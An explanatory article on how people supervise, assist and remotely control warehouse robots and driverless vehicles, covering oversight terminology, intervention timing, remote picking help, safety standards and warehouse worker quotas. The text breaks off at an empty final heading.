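# Human-on-the-loop supervision and human-in-the-loop control of autonomous machines in warehouses and on roads

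## What it means to be in, on or out of the control loop

Autonomous machines carry out all or part of a task without a person directing each movement. They carry shelves, pick goods out of bins and move pallets in warehouses, and drive taxis, shuttles and trucks on public roads. Almost all of them still depend on people, who may steer the machine, watch it and step in when something looks wrong, or answer its requests from a remote office. Engineers and regulators describe these arrangements by the person's place in the machine's control loop.

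In a control loop, a machine repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts. Each action changes the surroundings, so the machine has to sense them again. A driverless car goes through this cycle many times a second. A warehouse arm that picks goods also goes through a slower cycle once per item, in which it photographs the bin, chooses a grip, and lifts the item. A person can do any of these three steps for the machine, check them, or leave them to the machine.

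In human-in-the-loop control, the machine acts only with a person's input. The input may be continuous, as when a warehouse worker drives a forklift from a desk using a joystick and a video feed, or when someone in a control room steers a car over a data link. It may also be given for each decision, as when a picking arm lifts an item only after a person approves its grip.

In human-on-the-loop supervision, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop, correct or redirect it. For example, a floor supervisor follows a fleet of mobile robots on a screen and can halt the robots in an aisle. Similarly, a partially automated car controls its own steering and speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times.

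With on-request assistance, nobody has to watch the machine continuously, because it requests help when its confidence is low. A picking robot that cannot detect where one parcel ends and the next begins sends a picture to a remote worker, who marks the edge. A driverless taxi facing a blocked lane sends its camera views to an office, where someone suggests a way round. The person may be in the loop for that one decision, then turns to another machine.

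Someone who neither controls the machine nor watches it is out of the loop. For drivers, *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) defines all three terms by whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how closely the driver monitors the situation. Under that definition, a driver who looks down at a phone while the car steers itself has gone from on the loop to out of it, although nothing about the car has changed. A person can therefore leave the role the designer assigned within a second or two.

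### Where the terms come from

Much of the vocabulary is older than driverless cars and comes from work on remotely operated robots. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer goals, plans and limits from time to time and the machine carries them out using its own sensors. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) quotes his 1989 account, in which he contrasted this arrangement with direct and continuous human control but acknowledged that people used the word "teleoperation" for both.

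In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the person. Levels five and six matter most here. At level five, the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves, so the machine stays still if the person is away from the desk. At level six, the computer announces the action and goes ahead unless the person stops it within a limited time, so the machine moves even if the person is away.

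In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, whereas a single scale implies that the whole machine is more or less automatic. A remote worker who tells a car that a row of cones marks a closed lane is helping only with analysis, and the car does everything else. They intended the model as a guide to which functions to automate and how far, because they argued that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it.

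"On the loop" became common through military writing about drones and weapons. A 2009 US Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft predicted that people would move from being in the loop to being on it, where they would monitor how the aircraft carried out certain decisions. In debates about weapons, a person in the loop must approve each attack, as at level five, while a person on the loop can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead, as at level six.

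### Conflicting labels and four questions

Companies do not use these words consistently. Bogdoll and colleagues collected the terms in standards, company material, research papers and laws, and found no common vocabulary. Waymo used "fleet response", Aurora "teleassist" and Argo AI "remote guidance" for broadly similar services. "Teleoperation" meant steering the vehicle in some sources and drawing a path for it in others.

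"In the loop" is also used inconsistently. Vendors of warehouse picking robots commonly sell on-request help as "human in the loop". The road industry tends to avoid the phrase because it suggests that someone else is driving. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked developers of driverless vehicles to describe their remote staff. The robotaxi company Zoox replied that these workers are not "in the loop" unless the vehicle sends a request. Yet Zoox cited, in a footnote, an article on the same staff that has "humans-in-the-loop" in its web address. Both usages are defensible, because the warehouse vendors name the whole service after the moment when a person answers a request, while Zoox describes the time between requests.

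The word "dispatcher" can refer to different roles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's reply rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because Waymo's staff do not follow a car.

Four questions describe an arrangement better than any of these labels:

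- Who starts the intervention?
- What may the person do: advise, veto, stop or drive?
- How much time is there?
- What does the machine do if nobody answers?

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, distinguishes two human roles by who starts an intervention. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he calls a person a supervisor if that person has to notice the problem, and a decider if the machine has to notice it and request a decision. He lists four other roles (operating the equipment, responding to incidents, standing by and maintaining the equipment), but the distinction between supervisor and decider matters most for safety. A supervisor can fail by not looking, which a decider cannot, though the machine can fail to request a decision. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) adds passengers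 as a third party who can start an intervention, and separates interventions on a moving vehicle from those on a vehicle that has already stopped.

The person's role ranges from making suggestions that the machine can reject to taking full control of steering and brakes. Aurora's staff can only make suggestions. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, remote staff suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The company told Markey that the vehicle can still reject, adjust or delay these manoeuvres. Tesla also lets its staff drive the car at low speed as a last resort.

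Whether a person is in the loop often depends on what the machine does when nobody answers. Motional, another robotaxi developer, described a car that comes to a safe stop, proposes a plan and requests help. If remote staff cannot resolve the situation, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone out. For that decision the person is in the loop, because the car does not proceed without them. Waymo's cars keep working on the problem while the request is open, and the company reports that they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. The request looks the same on the worker's screen, but the car's action does not depend on the reply. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

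### Monitoring, assisting and driving from afar

In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published definitions for road vehicles that the French Ministry for Transportation reproduces. Remote monitoring is continual oversight of a vehicle from beyond line of sight. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when an event occurs that its automated driving system (ADS) cannot manage. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a driver, within stated limits. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs some or all of that task in real time, including braking, steering or accelerating.

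One person may do more than one of these jobs. Zoox wrote that its remote team both monitors the fleet and gives guidance on request. Waymo's remote assistants do not monitor vehicles. Monitoring alone does not give anyone the power to act, so a company that says it "monitors" its vehicles has not answered any of the four questions.

AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a typical case of remote assistance. A driverless vehicle encounters construction equipment in its lane, and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where it is not normally allowed to drive. The vehicle sends its sensor data to a remote assistant, who checks the images and confirms that the shoulder is the right way through. The vehicle then drives itself along the markings.

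The AVSC holds that such assistance is not safety-critical, because the vehicle keeps responsibility for driving safely. Koopman called the AVSC's document "useful and timely" in an interview with AutoVision News, but he now rejects that conclusion. He argues that there is no reason to request answers that never change what the vehicle does, and that if an answer does change it, a wrong one can contribute to a crash. The companies say in their defence that the ADS checks every suggestion and refuses unsafe ones. This check works for hazards the ADS can perceive, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It works much less well in one of Koopman's own examples, where the vehicle requests help with whether a traffic light is red or green. The vehicle sent the request because it could not identify the colour itself, so it has little with which to catch a mistake.

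The definitions are inconsistent here. The AVSC lists classifying an unknown object as a remote assistance task, but Bogdoll and colleagues point out that recognising objects is part of the driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform alone.

Discussions of road automation also use six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The levels describe how the person and the system split the driving task.

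| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with the system doing either steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, within stated limits | System | A person who must be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | System, within stated limits | System | System |
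| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

At level 4 and above, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. This is a stable stopped state, such as being parked on the shoulder, for when the vehicle cannot continue.

The levels give little information about remote staff. A robotaxi may have a remote assistant, a response crew that travels to stuck cars, and occasionally a person at the wheel, and still be classified as level 4. Koopman concludes that the levels have nothing to do with the human roles. Bogdoll and colleagues, however, treat a level 4 vehicle as working at level 1 or 2 while someone drives it remotely out of trouble.

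### The time condition

A person can prevent harm only if everything the intervention requires fits into the time available:

detection + latency + understanding + action < time budget

Detection time is how long it takes before the person or the machine detects a problem. Latency is the delay in sending signals between the machine and a remote person, and is zero for someone in the driver's seat. Understanding is the time needed to work out what is happening and choose a response, and action is the time needed to make the input. The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when intervention can still prevent harm.

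A car travels much farther while a remote worker assesses the scene and replies than it does during the network delay, even if the worker is on another continent. Suppose the car is moving at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second. If a signal takes 0.3 seconds for the round trip between car and office, the car travels 4.7 metres in that time, roughly its own length. That delay is realistic, since Waymo gave Markey a median one-way figure of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for its staff abroad. If the worker takes 5 seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car travels another 78 metres.

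Suppose an obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 35 mph. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 17.5 metres. That leaves 62.5 metres in which to start braking, a time budget of 4 seconds. If a driver in the seat needs 1 second to notice the obstacle, 1 to understand the situation and half a second to reach the pedal, braking starts after 2.5 seconds and the car stops in time. A remote supervisor who is already watching and reacts equally fast needs 2.8 seconds and also stops the car in time. If a remote assistant's answer takes 5 seconds to arrive, the car is by then 2 metres from the obstacle and still at full speed.

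These reaction times are assumptions, and measured ones vary a great deal, but the conclusion holds even if they change quite a lot. The companies have reached it too. Zoox wrote that its staff do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision, and Waymo wrote that its requests for help are not meant for collision avoidance. The AVSC's definitions similarly put choosing a lane or a gap in traffic on a scale of seconds, and steering within the lane or braking for a sudden hazard on a scale of milliseconds, so advice that arrives after a few seconds can still help with the choice of a lane.

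A mobile robot in a warehouse can wait for a reply more easily than a car can. At an assumed 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 7.5 metres during a 5-second reply, but it can stop within a metre or two and wait. Once it has stopped, the time budget usually has no fixed end, though the delay reduces throughput, for example by blocking an aisle or making an order leave late. A car can also stop and wait, but if it stops in a traffic lane, the drivers behind it have limited time to react, because at 65 mph they come 29 metres closer every second.

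### The hardest tasks and the least practice

The time condition assumes that a person always needs a second to notice and a second to understand. Automation changes those times, mostly for the worse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes taking over when the automation fails.

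Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may take over and handle the process like a novice, overshooting the target and then correcting too far the other way. By the time the operator takes over, something has usually gone wrong, so the task calls for more skill than normal work does. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

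The operator also lacks a picture of the present situation. People who control a process by hand keep in mind predictions about what it will do next, which take time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once has to act on minimal information.

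Watching the automation does not solve the problem, because people are poor at watching for rare events. The longer a person watches for a rare signal, the more often they miss it, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not help much either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

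The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been supervising an automatic system are slower and worse at taking over when it fails than people who were doing the task themselves. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task that an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, could automate to different degrees. After the program failed, people with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide. People who had kept more control lost less of that awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. If so, putting better data on a supervisor's screen would not solve the problem by itself.

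The time condition becomes harder to meet because the vigilance decrement slows detection, the out-of-the-loop problem slows understanding, and lost practice makes the action itself slower and clumsier. Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies of plant operators and pilots, so it can't be used to estimate how many seconds a car driver loses. It does explain why a supervisor who could take over easily on the first day may be unable to after a year in which nothing went wrong. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might need the greatest investment in training.

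On-request assistance avoids part of this. Staff don't have to watch a screen on which nothing happens, and those who answer requests all day get plenty of practice. But they have not been following the scene before each request, so they start with no knowledge of the situation. The arrangement also depends on the machine detecting when it needs help. Koopman told AutoVision News that the danger lies in a vehicle that should have called for help but drives on without detecting the problem. If nobody is supervising the vehicle, the failure may go unnoticed.

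Bainbridge's remedy was for a system to shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air cannot do that, so someone or something has to stabilise it. If a failure can do its damage within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Most warehouse robots can shut down simply and cheaply. A truck on a freeway can shut down too, but it first has to find somewhere to stop.

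## Remote staff who resolve picking robots' failures

A picking cell consists of a robot arm, a camera and a supply of goods, usually behind a fence. The arm lifts out one item at a time and puts it on a conveyor, in a box or on a mobile robot. Although the movements are repetitive, the goods vary widely. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) shows piles from Amazon's warehouses that contain plush toys, transparent containers, round bottles and heavy boxes. When the arm cannot complete a pick, someone has to help. Some companies employ people to do this from a desk, often in another city.

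### One pick, step by step

The cycle starts with a colour image and a depth image of the pile. Software outlines each visible item and proposes several grasps. In the cells that Wang and colleagues describe, a proposed grasp specifies where the gripper touches the item, at what angle, and which suction cups are on. A model trained on past picks then estimates each grasp's probability of success. Amazon's parcel-sorting arms, called Robin, rank the grasps by this estimate and carry out the highest-ranked one they can reach without a collision (Li, Keipour and colleagues, *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, 2023).

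A cell with remote staff can also have a confidence threshold, the lowest confidence at which the robot may act alone. Plus One Robotics of San Antonio, Texas, sells such a system to parcel carriers. Its chief executive, Erik Nieves, said in an April 2024 interview with Robotics 24/7, *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*, that the software requests help whenever its confidence is below the threshold. The request goes to a remote worker whom the company calls a crew chief.

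The crew chief hears a beep, sees a picture from the robot's camera, and usually clicks on the next parcel, which the arm then picks. In an example from Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, the picture shows an empty tote, so the worker clicks "Empty" and the robot moves on to the next tote. This is on-request assistance, although DC Velocity reports that crew chiefs also watch video feeds of the robots, so they do some supervision too.

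After each attempt, the system has to detect whether the pick worked. The robot in *Picking Bins Empty* (2026), a study of industrial parts, measures the width of its gripper after closing it, but this check does not detect tangled parts that come out together. Plus One uses a second camera above where parcels land, partly to detect when the arm has picked up two at once. A robot can also try a simpler remedy before a person intervenes. For example, if the robot in *Picking Bins Empty* finds no collision-free grasp, it can photograph the bin up to two more times.

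Finally, the system stores the picture with the person's answer, and engineers use both to retrain the model. Plus One deliberately leaves some answers out of the retraining. Nieves gave the example of a box that bursts in the cell. A robot could learn to put the loose contents on the conveyor one by one, but the sorting machines further along handle only parcels.

### Where to set the threshold

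A higher threshold prevents some failed picks but produces more requests. This trade-off exists because the estimates are imperfect. Wang and colleagues' best model scored 0.906 on a measure that Li and colleagues define as the probability that the model ranks a random successful pick above a random failed one, so the failed pick had the higher score in about 9 of every 100 such pairs. Any threshold will therefore let some bad grasps through and hold back some good ones.

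The best threshold depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that an answer takes *A* seconds and always works, and that a failed attempt costs *L* seconds in total, including any help afterwards. If the estimated probability of success is *p*, the robot should request help when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *A*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *A*/*L*

If an answer takes 15 seconds and a failed grasp leaves the item in the bin, the robot loses a 6-second cycle plus the 15 seconds, so *L* is 21 and the threshold is 0.29. The robot should then try almost any grasp. If a failed grasp drops the item on the floor and someone needs five minutes to come and clear it up, *L* is 300 and the threshold rises to 0.95. A single threshold for every product is therefore a crude compromise, because a glass jar needs a higher one than a bag of socks.

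The rule works only if actions with an estimated success probability of 0.95 succeed 95 times in 100. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes a way to choose the threshold for robots that plan with a language model. The robot lists possible actions and keeps those that score above the threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it requests help. Engineers use past examples to set the threshold so that the right action stays on the list in a chosen share of new cases.

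*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) points out that limiting only errors may lead the robot to request help far too often. The paper's method therefore also limits the rate of requests, provided that some setting satisfies both limits. These guarantees assume that new cases resemble the past examples, which is doubtful in a warehouse where new products and packaging keep arriving.

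### Plus One's case study

Plus One's small study *Robots Work, People Rule*, by Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, examines what happens when the goods change. It covers one pick-and-place system at a production site, which ran for 15 weeks with a vision model trained on about 9,000 images. In this system the robot tried first, and a failed pick triggered a request for help from a crew chief. The crew chief saw the same image as the robot and clicked on a suitable item, and the robot was working again within 5 to 6 seconds.

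The system completed about 36,000 pick cycles, and about 23,000 (64%) triggered a request. Suay and colleagues attribute this to goods that differed from the training images. They measured the model's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably it finds the objects in a picture. The model scored 0.95 on its original test images but 0.58 on images from the warehouse. After they retrained it on the crew chiefs' answers, it scored 0.82 on the warehouse images and still 0.95 on the original ones.

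This is good evidence that people's answers can improve the vision model. It is weak evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that human help sustained production, because the paper gives no throughput figures and has no comparison system. The paper also does not report whether the robot made fewer requests after retraining, which would matter most to a customer. All three authors worked for Plus One. The volume was also low. The system's 36,000 cycles in 15 weeks average 2,400 a week, or four hours of work for a cell that makes 600 picks an hour.

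Plus One Robotics (2026) announced in April that its robots had passed 2 billion successful picks, twice as many as two years earlier. This total is much larger than the company's earlier figures but less informative, because it does not show how many picks needed a person. The company is the only source for the total, the usual answer time of about six seconds, and the claim that one crew chief can handle 20 or more robots.

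### What the waiting costs

Suppose a cell makes 600 picks an hour when it never has to wait for help, which is one every 6 seconds. If 2% of picks need help and each answer takes 15 seconds, the wait averages 0.3 seconds per pick. The cell then completes 571 picks an hour, about 5% fewer.

The same calculation shows why companies pay for remote staff. Suay and colleagues note that a worker who has to walk to the cell can take minutes. The table allows three minutes for the walk and the repair. It also includes the case study's request rate with an answer time of 5.5 seconds.

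| Share of picks needing help | Wait per request | Average time per pick | Picks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.0 s | 600 |
| 2% | 15 s, remote answer | 6.3 s | 571 |
| 2% | 180 s, worker walks over | 9.6 s | 375 |
| 64% | 5.5 s, remote answer | 9.5 s | 378 |

A robot that needs help on most picks but gets quick remote answers would do about as well as one that rarely needs help but has to wait for someone to walk over. This may explain how a company could put a model into production even though it sent 64% of its cycles to a person.

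The faster a robot works, the more cycles it loses for each second it waits. Nieves said that parcel customers expect at least 25 cycles a minute, or 1,500 an hour. If 2% of those need a six-second answer, the cell waits 30 × 6 = 180 seconds, the same 5% of the hour as before. He did not expect answers to get much faster, so further gains have to come from fewer requests. The waits would be longer if several robots requested help from the same person at once.

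### Remote control at Symbotic and automatic fallbacks at Amazon

Symbotic builds automated storage systems in which mobile robots carry cases of goods through dense racks at over 20 miles per hour. A robot may stall because a case has an open flap or sits crooked on the shelf. It first tries to recover by itself. Symbotic's *Teleoperations* explains that if this fails, a remote operator can replay the attempt, look through the robot's cameras and guide it along ten axes of motion until the case is on the robot or the shelf.

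Symbotic's remote steering is human-in-the-loop control, and it needs a better connection than Plus One's clicks do. A Plus One crew chief's answer still works if it arrives half a second late, because the parcels are not moving. Symbotic's operator steers a machine in contact with a load, and so needs live video and readings of the motor forces. But the robot has already stopped before the operator takes over.

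Symbotic claims that remote operators can correct nearly 90% of recovery situations. In the rest, staff have to shut down a small section of the system and go in. Only the company has reported the 90% figure, and it gives no date or number of stalls. Symbotic also reports that its robots travelled more than 200 million miles in 2025 and that its systems processed 2.23 billion cases. With that much traffic, even a very low stall rate could leave a lot of work for the staff who go in.

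Amazon has published much more detailed results, though in papers by its own engineers. In a paper at the peer-reviewed conference Robotics: Science and Systems, Li and colleagues compared six ways of choosing grasps on the Robin arms, with about 1.16 million picks for each. The usual hand-written rules succeeded on 92.3% of picks. Ranking grasps by the learned estimate raised this to 93.7%, which cut the number of failures by almost a fifth. If a Robin arm finds no workable grasp, the conveyor clears the pile and brings the next one, so the arm does not wait for an answer from remote staff.

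Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe Amazon robots that push goods into crowded fabric shelves. Human annotators checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.86% |
| Item not stored, robot kept hold of it | 9.31% |
| Item fell to the floor | 3.77% |
| Other defect, such as an item hanging out | 0.82% |
| Damage | 0.24% |

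In the 9.31% of attempts where the robot kept hold of the item, it put the item back in a buffer and tried another item. The software is designed to risk these failures because a wasted cycle does less harm than leaving usable shelf space empty. In March 2025 the robots stored 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

These results show that a robot can set a problem aside and carry on instead of getting remote help, though they do not measure remote help itself. Someone still deals with part of what the robot sets aside. Plus One offers carriers such as DHL a similar fallback. When the robot picks two items at once, the conveyor runs backwards and drops them into a reject bin for an employee to sort out. People also remove difficult goods beforehand. In Amazon's stowing system, a worker inspects every item and keeps out unsuitable ones such as liquids, so the success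 rate applies only to goods that passed this check.

### When an idle robot is not safe enough

If a robot does wait for an answer and none comes, its arm usually stays idle behind its fence, which is the simple, cheap kind of shutdown that Bainbridge recommended. A late answer therefore reduces throughput but seldom endangers anyone.

Dropped loads are an exception. Suction cups hold a box only while the vacuum lasts, so stopping the arm does not always secure the load. A fallen item may also lie where people walk, and remote staff cannot pick it up with a click. At the rates Hudson and colleagues report, one stowing robot drops roughly ten items an hour. Falls caused more than a quarter of the damage they recorded.

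A person inside the cell is a more serious exception. A crew chief who sees only a picture of a bin cannot tell whether a technician is standing next to the arm, so the decision to restart must depend on a person or safety device at the cell. Symbotic shuts down a section before anyone enters it, and no one has to enter when its remote operators resolve a stall.

Remote staff for mobile robots follow a similar rule. Michael Sayre, co-founder of the support company Cognicept, told The Robot Report that a robot locks itself after an unexpected movement, for example when it hits a shoe below the view of its laser sensor. His staff can release such locks remotely. If the robot has tipped over, they keep it locked until they have examined all the sensor data and alerted someone, since a hasty release is more dangerous than a delay.

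### The dispute over warehouses without staff

Some in the industry expect "dark warehouses", which need no lights because nobody works in them. According to MH&L's *Half of New Warehouses Will Be Human-Optional by 2030*, the research firm Gartner predicts that companies will design half of new warehouses in developed markets around robots by 2030, with people optional. But in the same forecast people still handle exceptions, so it describes warehouses with few staff, a weaker claim than the headline suggests.

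Ocado Group, a British grocery technology company, says its robotic picking arms work at 14 centres and have made more than 350 million picks. It says the arms at Luton, its most advanced site, pick about half of the order volume from a range of 45,000 products. MHW Magazine's *Automation gains drive restructuring at Ocado as robotics productivity rises* reports planned job cuts at the company, and adds that highly automated centres typically need fewer warehouse operatives but more technicians and engineers.

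Nieves holds that exceptions will always need people. If a company trained its robots on every product in the building and then removed the staff, he said, the system would work "for about two days", until a new package arrived or a familiar product came in promotional wrapping. Elliot Katz, co-founder of the remote-forklift company Phantom Auto, argued in DC Velocity that the pandemic was the ideal moment for robots to replace warehouse workers, but they did not. That is evidence only of what robots could not do at the time. Both men also had a commercial interest in the question because they ran companies that sold human help for machines. Ocado has one too, because it sells robots.

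More recent evidence partly supports the sceptics. In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Paul Miller, an analyst at Forrester, says that most physical automation in factories and logistics is not autonomous, because a person controls it remotely or it follows a fixed program. *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025), which tested a robot that stocks supermarket shelves, shows how small error rates add up. The robot handled over 98% of 724 objects correctly, but 9 of its 70 tasks ended with something wrong, though only one of those nine needed a person to intervene.

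Whether Nieves is right depends on whether models learn new goods faster than new goods arrive. In his company's case study, the vision model did badly on unfamiliar goods, as he would predict, but retraining recovered nearly two thirds of the lost precision. Robots may also be able to learn without people's answers. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025), another Amazon paper, proposes training better models on the outcomes of the fleet's own picks. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) still relies on people's corrections but shares each one with the whole fleet.

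However, better models do not necessarily reduce the number of remote staff needed. The number of requests for help is the number of picks multiplied by the share that need help, so if picks double while that share halves, the staff have as much work as before. The totals that Plus One, Symbotic and Ocado advertise show the growth in volume, but the dispute depends on the share of picks that need help.

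The remote job may also shrink well before the local one does. Choosing which parcel to pick is a judgement about an image, and every answer can become training data for the next model. Clearing up a burst box is physical work. Nieves told DC Velocity that a crew chief who sees a blown suction cup, or DVDs all over the floor, has to call someone in the building.

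## Workers on the floor among mobile robot fleets

The people who clear up burst boxes are a small part of the staff in a robotic warehouse. Many more people store, pick and pack goods, and software decides what they handle next and often how fast they work. In a fulfilment centre, which stores goods and packs them for individual customers, the same software also directs a fleet of mobile robots, which a few people supervise.

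Amazon's robotic centres use a design from Kiva Systems (now Amazon Robotics), in which robots carry storage shelves, called pods, to people at stations. *Efficient order picking methods in robotic mobile fulfillment systems* (2019) explains that the system has to choose a robot, a pod, a path and a station for each incoming order. The paper also notes that pickers in a traditional warehouse spend 70% of their working time searching and travelling. The robots take over most of this work.

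According to the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a "stow" worker at a station takes goods from a bin, turns, and places them in a tall pod. A "pick" worker finds the right item in a pod and puts it in a bin for the packers.

### Who can stop the robots, and who can refuse the work

Fleet supervisors are on the loop, so the robots keep moving unless one of them intervenes. They also send technicians to stalled robots.

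A picker's role is harder to classify. The pod waits until the picker takes the item or reports it missing, so in a narrow sense the process depends on human input, as in human-in-the-loop control. But the picker doesn't choose the item or when the next pod arrives.

| Person | What this person can usually stop | What this person can usually refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet supervisor | One robot, an aisle or the whole floor | To put a robot or an area back into service |
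| Technician | The robots in a zone, before going in | To enter until the robots have stopped |
| Picker or stower | Nearby equipment in an emergency | A damaged or missing item, but seldom the pace |

The software runs a second control loop, in which it measures a worker's output and compares it with a target. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's fulfilment centres, describes how warehouses take these measurements from workers' handheld devices. The Senate HELP Committee lists three of Amazon's measures: tasks per hour, the time allowed for each task, and the time a worker spends not actively completing a task. When a worker can't keep up, automated systems start a disciplinary procedure that can end in dismissal.

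Amazon replies that its expectations are reasonable because it bases them on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. Workers can look up their own performance at any time. But such a target has no fixed upper limit and can rise if most of the team speeds up.

The power to stop equipment is less useful if workers face consequences for using it. One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that the rule in practice was "Don't stop the conveyor for any reason." Others said they regularly skipped precautions, such as asking a colleague to help with a heavy item, to keep up. These are individual accounts, and Amazon disputes that such anecdotes prove anything. The committee's staff recommended a bill that would ban quotas that keep workers from following safety standards. Another bill would stop employers from relying only on automated systems to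 discipline or dismiss people, which would put a person in the loop for those decisions.

### Stopping without waiting for a supervisor

A person watching a screen could not reliably prevent a robot from hitting a worker. Given the total reaction time of 2.5 seconds assumed earlier for an attentive person, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 3.75 metres before it began to brake. A supervisor of a large fleet would also be looking at something else most of the time, and would suffer from the vigilance decrement. Warehouses therefore use sensors on the robots and physical barriers to prevent collisions.

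A protective stop is an automatic halt that a safety device triggers, for example when a laser scanner detects a leg in the robot's path. The robot keeps its task in memory, so it can often continue once the path is clear. An emergency stop is a manual halt, usually made by pressing a red button, which someone must reset before the machine can restart.

Speed-and-separation monitoring is a more gradual method, which comes from the safety rules for industrial robot arms. The machine may move near a person only while the distance between them is at least

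*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d* + *m*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the machine, *v*ᵣ the machine's speed, *t*ᵣ the time its sensors and controls need to react, *t*ₛ the time it needs to brake, *d* its braking distance, and *m* a margin for measurement errors and an outstretched arm. The rules set *v*ₕ to a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second unless the person's actual speed is known.

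A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs a separation of about 3.2 metres from a person if it reacts in 0.2 seconds, brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. The person's own walking accounts for 1.9 metres of that distance. If the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second, 1.2 metres is enough. Slowing down early can therefore let a robot keep working in an aisle where it would otherwise stop repeatedly.

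ISO 3691-4 is the main international standard for driverless industrial trucks, a category that includes many mobile robots. It requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop before its rigid parts or load hit them. Some trucks detect people with a scanner, others with a soft bumper that stops the truck on contact. The stop does not depend on a supervisor or the fleet software.

The standard also divides the floor into zones. Where people may walk freely, there must be enough clearance beside the truck's route that nobody gets trapped against a wall or rack. Where clearance is too small or the truck has to switch off its detection, for instance to drive under a load, the truck must move very slowly and give a warning. Other areas are open only to authorised staff or are enclosed by barriers, and opening a gate stops the trucks inside.

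The detection system must meet performance level d, a reliability class that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. That limit is strict for one machine, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 20 hours a day accumulates 7.3 million hours in a year. If their detection systems are near the limit, the fleet could still have about seven dangerous failures a year. Such a failure hurts someone only if a person is in the way before the system detects the fault.

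Automatic stops have other gaps. Manufacturers test detection with stationary cylinders that represent a leg and a person lying down, but people move, and someone who steps out from behind a rack may be too close for any robot to stop in time. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) discusses an earlier review that found safety standards were quickly falling behind the technology.

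Separating workers from robots avoids these problems but changes the work. *New team mates in the warehouse* (2022), a review of research on warehouse staff and machines, distinguishes coexistence, in which people and machines share a zone and a shift, from cooperation, in which they also work on the same order, and collaboration, which adds physical contact or handovers. The review found only 13 articles matching the behavioural problems identified in its interviews with practitioners, and noted that designers often neglect the views of the workers concerned.

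### The injury evidence

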